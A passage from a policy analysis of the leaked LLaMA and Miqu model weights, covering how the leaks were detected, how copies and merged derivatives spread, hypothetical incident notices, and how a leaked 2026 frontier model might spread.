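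These were deliberate violations, whereas a government whose company has been robbed has less to hide. It might still keep quiet to protect the company's reputation or to avoid telling rivals that a powerful model had been stolen. WHO's power to question a state would have worked for LLaMA and Miqu because anyone could see the files online. After a secret theft, an AI body would not know there was anything to ask about.

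## How the two leaks were detected and how far the copies spread

A duty to report lost weights works only if somebody notices the loss. As far as anyone knows, users of public websites noticed both leaks before the developers did. Within days people were running copies on rented and home computers, and hobbyists soon built new models from them. There appears to be no documented case of serious harm traced to either leak.

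### Who noticed, and what the logs could have shown

LLaMA was easy to recognise because llamanon labelled it as LLaMA when posting it, and by about 5 March Presser's download from Meta's server had given the public good evidence that the files were genuine. Outsiders had no official copy of Miqu to compare, so they had no confirmation until Mensch provided it three to five days after the upload.

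The leaker's download link gives some idea of what Meta could have seen on its own network. Presser, writing as theshawwn (2023) in an archived version of his download page, noted at 2:43 a.m. US Central time that the link had stopped working. A later version of shawwn's page dates this to 5 March. The link had therefore worked for up to 64 hours after llamanon posted the torrent, but it stopped within about two hours of Presser's announcement. If Meta closed the link deliberately, it reacted much faster to a burst of traffic on its own server than to a torrent on other people's computers.

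The first download from the link, by someone Meta had approved, would have looked like any other in Meta's server logs. llamanon then shared the files from another computer, and none of that traffic passed through Meta's network. The logs could have shown a problem only once strangers began to use the same link.

Mistral was in a worse position to detect its leak, because it had no reason to see the customer's copy again after delivering it. The customer's network might have recorded an upload of about 116 gigabytes, the combined size of the three files, unless the employee had first taken them home on a disk.

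A developer has to look outside its own network to catch a leak by a trusted recipient. Searching 4chan and GitHub for "LLaMA" would have found the LLaMA leak within hours. A search for "Mistral" on Hugging Face would have turned up Miqu's prompt format, but among many legitimate versions of Mistral's open models.

Searching for exact copies of a file would not have been enough, because converting a model to another number format changes the file's checksum. When 152334H gave the same prompt to a converted Miqu and to one of the leaked files, the two answers began with almost the same sentence and then diverged. A developer would have to compare the weights themselves or many answers, and could automate this for new uploads of about the right size.

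Meta had more people to suspect than Mistral did. According to The New York Times (2023), Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company and soon received more than 100,000 requests for access. The first figure is a partial answer to the senators' question about how many people Meta had approved, although the number approved by 2 March may have been much smaller. Meta might have had thousands of suspects unless it could match the link in the torrent to one applicant. No public account shows that Meta identified anyone.

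Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that forensic watermarks are effective and cheap. A watermark helps only after someone has found a leaked copy, so it could have shortened Meta's search for the leaker but not the time Meta took to notice the leak.

### Copies, conversions and merges

People were running LLaMA within two days. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reproduced a 4 March post by Twitter user David Rose, who had loaded the smallest model into about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, an amount available on the largest gaming cards of the time. The torrent downloaded at about 11 megabytes a second that day, according to shawwn, so the full set took around six hours. By the next morning, a Hacker News user was running the largest model on a single A100 chip, rented for $1.50 an hour, after rounding each weight to one byte. Presser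 had expected to need eight such chips.

Later in March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that runs quantised models on ordinary computers. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that Willison had the 13-billion-parameter model working on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory. llama.cpp contains no weights, so both licensed researchers and people with leaked copies could use it. It also made the next leak easier to use, because Miqu Dev's files were in llama.cpp's format and anyone who already had the program and enough memory could run them on the day of the upload.

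Download counts for LLaMA are large but hard to interpret. An unofficial copy of the smallest model, huggyllama's *llama-7b* on Hugging Face, had 193,615 downloads in the month before a February 2025 snapshot, and its page still showed 189,033 in June 2026. The instructions on the page limit use to people who have Meta's approval and have either lost their own copy or had trouble converting it. Some people may have ignored this, but the leak can't account for all the downloads. The counts also don't measure how many people downloaded the model, since a program that fetches it for every test run can add to the total many times.

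The origin of other copies is even less certain. One Hugging Face user who uploaded a copy of the smallest LLaMA took its licence notice from another user's page and offered to delete the files if they broke a policy. Neither the notice nor the offer shows whether the weights first came from the torrent or from an approved researcher.

The figures for Miqu are much smaller but easier to attribute. Mistral never published the model, so the public versions almost certainly derive from Miqu Dev's files. *miqu-1-70b-sf* dates 152334H's 16-bit conversion to 30 January 2024, the day before Mensch's statement. 152334H had already seen a faulty conversion by another user, alpindale, so at least two people were working on the files by then. Their work mattered because common tools for training and merging models expect the 16-bit format.

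New models based on Miqu followed almost at once. A version that two hobbyists, Undi and IkariDev, had trained further came out on 31 January, according to Featherless' *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024). The next day, Second State's *Run the leaked Mistral Medium, miqu-1-70b. Easy!* (2024) explained how to run the original. A merged model appeared on 2 February, according to Featherless' *BoreanGale-70B* (2024).

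Merging combines the weights of existing models, usually without any new training, so it costs much less than making a model from scratch. The maker of BoreanGale, one such merge, replaced about a tenth of Miqu's weights with those of another Llama-based model. The result averaged 76.48 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, slightly below the converted Miqu's 76.59. A larger merge, wolfram's *miquliz-120b-GGUF*, alternates layers from Miqu and a second 70-billion-parameter model, for a total of 120 billion parameters.

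By April 2025 Hugging Face listed 102 models made from 152334H's conversion: 50 merges, 25 models with further training, 14 quantised copies and 13 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. The list may be incomplete, since it depends on makers naming their source.

152334H had attached a licence that forbade merging, though the leaked model was somebody else's, and the licence evidently had little effect. A commenter on Hugging Face, apparently the maker of a merged version, called it pointless because weights are not subject to copyright, and thought this was also why Mistral had not sought removals. The commenter may be right about the law, but Meta had obtained removals without settling whether copyright covers weights.

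Interest in Miqu had faded by the time of the April 2025 snapshots. In the month before them, the conversion had 354 downloads and the original page on Hugging Face apparently had 712. Their combined total was about 0.5% of the monthly downloads of huggyllama's much smaller model.

These download counts miss people who used Miqu through hosting companies. On Replicate, a site that runs models for its customers, users had run spuuntries' *miqumaid-v1-70b-gguf*, a version of MiquMaid, 14,100 times by September 2024. Featherless was still offering another derivative, *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0*, in May 2026, with a note that it came from a leaked Mistral model.

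### Which work needed the leak

Stanford's Alpaca, the best-known early model built on LLaMA, probably didn't need the leak. University laboratories could apply to Meta for access, and the Alpaca team, which was withholding its own weights while it talked to Meta, is unlikely to have used a pirated copy. Alfredo Ortega's hate-speech chatbot, BasedGPT, didn't need the leak either if he downloaded the weights legitimately, as he says he did.

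Presser's work on LLaMA's default settings is a clearer case, because without the leak he would have needed Meta's approval first.

Most other work cannot be sorted into licensed and unlicensed use. In February 2025 huggyllama's page listed 590 adapters for the smallest LLaMA, and people with or without a licence could have used that page. Meta could compare the adapter makers' names with its list of approved applicants, but many of the makers use pseudonyms.

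A Chinese military project is the most serious use someone might be tempted to blame on the LLaMA leak. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers from institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had used one of Meta's models to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Published versions of the report differ on which model it was. The versions in South Africa's *Daily Maverick* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), The Japan Times (2024) and Taipei Times (2024) name Llama 2 13B.

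The version in Pakistan Today gives only "Llama 13B", as does The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. SiliconANGLE (2024) identified the model as part of the family's first release, but dated that release to February 2022, a year too early. All of these accounts rely on Reuters, so the number of newspapers that name Llama 2 is weak evidence of which release the model came from.

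The researchers didn't need a leak if they used Llama 2, which Meta had released openly in July 2023. If they used the original LLaMA, they could have got it from the torrent, an approved applicant or an unofficial copy. None of these accounts connects ChatBIT with the leak. Meta called the army's use unauthorised, but that objection concerns its licence, not how the researchers obtained the weights.

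### Harm, and the effect of open releases

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had good reason to cite the worst misuse of LLaMA they could find when they wrote to Meta three months after the leak. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), which gives the text of their letter, mentions only Tinder conversations and a withdrawn demonstration of Alpaca as examples involving LLaMA. It also mentions pornographic fakes made with Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, and malware, phishing and financial fraud involving ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI had kept to itself. The senators had found worse misuse of a model that had not leaked, but this does not show that LLaMA was safer, because ChatGPT had far more users.

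Later evidence is similarly limited. *Beyond the Binary*, from July 2025, reports that no widespread catastrophic misuse had been seen of open-weight models, the wider group of models whose weights anyone can download. It adds that this is not evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly and a dangerous one could be public before anyone tests it.

The lack of documented catastrophes is fairly reassuring about LLaMA and Miqu themselves, since both have been available for more than two and a half years, but it is much weaker evidence that they caused no smaller harms. A fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it, and a victim would have no reason to ask. Meta was unusually well placed to look for spam on its own platforms, and the senators asked whether it had tracked such misuse, but there is no public answer.

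Open releases also make it hard to say what the leaks changed. Llama 2 came out about four and a half months after the LLaMA torrent, and anyone could then download a capable model without an application. Less than three months after the Miqu leak, Meta openly released Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter model scored higher than Miqu on MMLU. After those releases, a person who misused a leaked model could usually have misused an open one instead.

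Meta's open models have also attracted more use. In August 2026, the Hugging Face page for *CodeLlama 7b hf*, a programming model based on Llama 2, showed 457,089 downloads in a month, more than twice the latest figure for huggyllama's copy of the original LLaMA. A better estimate of the leak's effect would count only work from before July 2023 and exclude work by approved applicants, whose names Meta would have to supply.

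The leak could have had a larger indirect effect if it persuaded Meta to release Llama 2 openly, but the New York Times gives some reason to doubt that it did. The newspaper reports that people at Meta favored openness before the leak. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, had long argued for open release, and its Paris researchers had wanted to publish LLaMA openly, but legal and policy staff objected. The leak may still have weakened the case for caution, since one of the outcomes the lawyers feared had already happened, but the newspaper does not report that it changed anyone's mind.

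### What each developer could have reported

The outlines below are hypothetical notices that neither company had to send. The 24-hour and five-day periods start at the posting, using VentureBeat's date of 28 January for Miqu, on the assumption that the developer noticed promptly. Where the facts are unknown, the tables describe what the developer could have filled in.

| LLaMA | Within 24 hours (3 March) | Within five days (7 March) | Who knew |
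|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A torrent claims to contain all four sizes | The files match the originals | The public, from about 5 March |
| Route | The torrent includes a download link that Meta issued | The applicant who received the link | Anyone could find the link, but only Meta could match it to a name |
| Other holders | The number of approved applicants | Their institutions and countries, and downloads through the leaked link | Only Meta |
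| Risk | Published test scores | Any unpublished safety tests | The public had the scores, Meta the rest |
| Response | Whether Meta has closed the link | Takedown requests so far | The public saw both happen |

Meta could have had its first notice ready in an hour or two, but Mistral would first have had to check whether the model was its own.

| Miqu | Within 24 hours (29 January) | Within five days (2 February) | Who knew |
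|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An upload resembles an early-access model | The files match, and whether the full-precision weights are safe | Only Mistral until 31 January, and only Mistral about the full-precision weights |
| Route | Not yet known | The customer, and what the watermark showed | The public learned only that a customer's employee was responsible |
| Other holders | The number of customers with a copy | Their names and contract terms | Only Mistral |
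| Risk | Age of the model | Safety tests, and results beside Mistral Medium | The public had its own test scores, Mistral the rest |
| Response | Whether customers have secured their copies and logs | Whether Mistral will seek removal | Only Mistral |

An official could have read most of the publicly known entries online. The list of other holders would have been the most useful part of either notice, because the official could have asked those organisations to check that their copies were secure. The leaker's identity would also have helped other AI companies, if the law allowed the authority to share it.

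The 24-hour notices would have been better for preserving evidence. Many organisations delete network logs on a schedule, and an early request to Mistral's customer could have saved records of who had copied the file. A developer could hardly have finished questioning the people involved on the first day, so the five-day notices would have been better for understanding the cause.

Neither deadline would have let an authority contain the weights. On 29 January an official could have asked Hugging Face to suspend Miqu's page while Mistral checked the files, which might have delayed 152334H's conversion. But when Microsoft withdrew its WizardLM 2 model in April 2024, a few hours after releasing it, because staff had missed a safety test, copies were already in circulation. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded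 the model before the withdrawal and then uploaded it again. By 2 February, when the five-day deadline for Miqu would have fallen, people had already trained Miqu further and merged it.

### Losses that leave no public trail

Outsiders know about LLaMA and Miqu because somebody posted the files where anyone could find them. A thief who sold the weights to one buyer would leave no torrent, test scores or list of merged versions. These two leaks are therefore very weak evidence of how many models developers have lost.

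The record of harm has the same bias. llamanon and Miqu Dev gave their files to hobbyists, most of whom wanted to chat, write stories or experiment. Someone who steals a model in secret probably has a more definite purpose, so the mild consequences of these two leaks are a poor guide to the harm a stolen model might cause. Other thefts also might not be discovered within days, as both leaks were.

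Anthropic's Mythos case in 2026 shows that the public may see little even when the weights stay with the developer. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat used the model on the day Anthropic announced it. They had guessed its location partly from leaked information about the company's past practice. The public learned of this from journalists. Anthropic could at least have recorded the group's activity on its servers, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

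To detect a silent theft from a customer, a developer would have to rely on the customer's logs, an informer or a chance discovery by the police. A watermark would help only if the police found the file or the thief later passed it to someone careless.

### A leak of a 2026 model

The largest current models would spread differently because they need more memory. Developers do not publish the sizes of their leading closed models, but a trillion weights is a reasonable illustration, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, had about that many. At half a byte per weight, such a model takes up 500 gigabytes. Downloading it at the speed of the LLaMA torrent on 4 March 2023 would take almost 13 hours, about twice as long as the full LLaMA set, and that wait would not deter many people.

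Running it would be harder. The weights alone would fill more than six 80-gigabyte chips, so a user would probably rent a server with eight, which would cost $12 an hour at the price the Hacker News user paid in 2023. Few hobbyists own such a machine, but a criminal group could easily afford to rent one, and a government could buy many. Because of the large size, fewer people would experiment at home, but the users who cause most concern would not be stopped.

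It would also make commercial hosts more important. An authority could ask companies like Replicate and Featherless not to offer the leaked model, which would leave many potential users with no convenient way to run it. A company that rents out bare servers would find it much harder to tell which model a customer was running unless it inspected the customer's private work.

Someone with a suitable server could get around the hardware limit by distilling the leaked model into a smaller one and posting that, though the smaller model would probably lose some of the original's ability. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools let people run quantised models on consumer hardware. The smaller model would reach a much larger and better-equipped group of users than LLaMA did.

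A leaked model would stay attractive for longer if it had a larger lead over open models. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap may have changed since then. If it is still similar, a leaked frontier model could remain the strongest downloadable model for longer than LLaMA or Miqu did.
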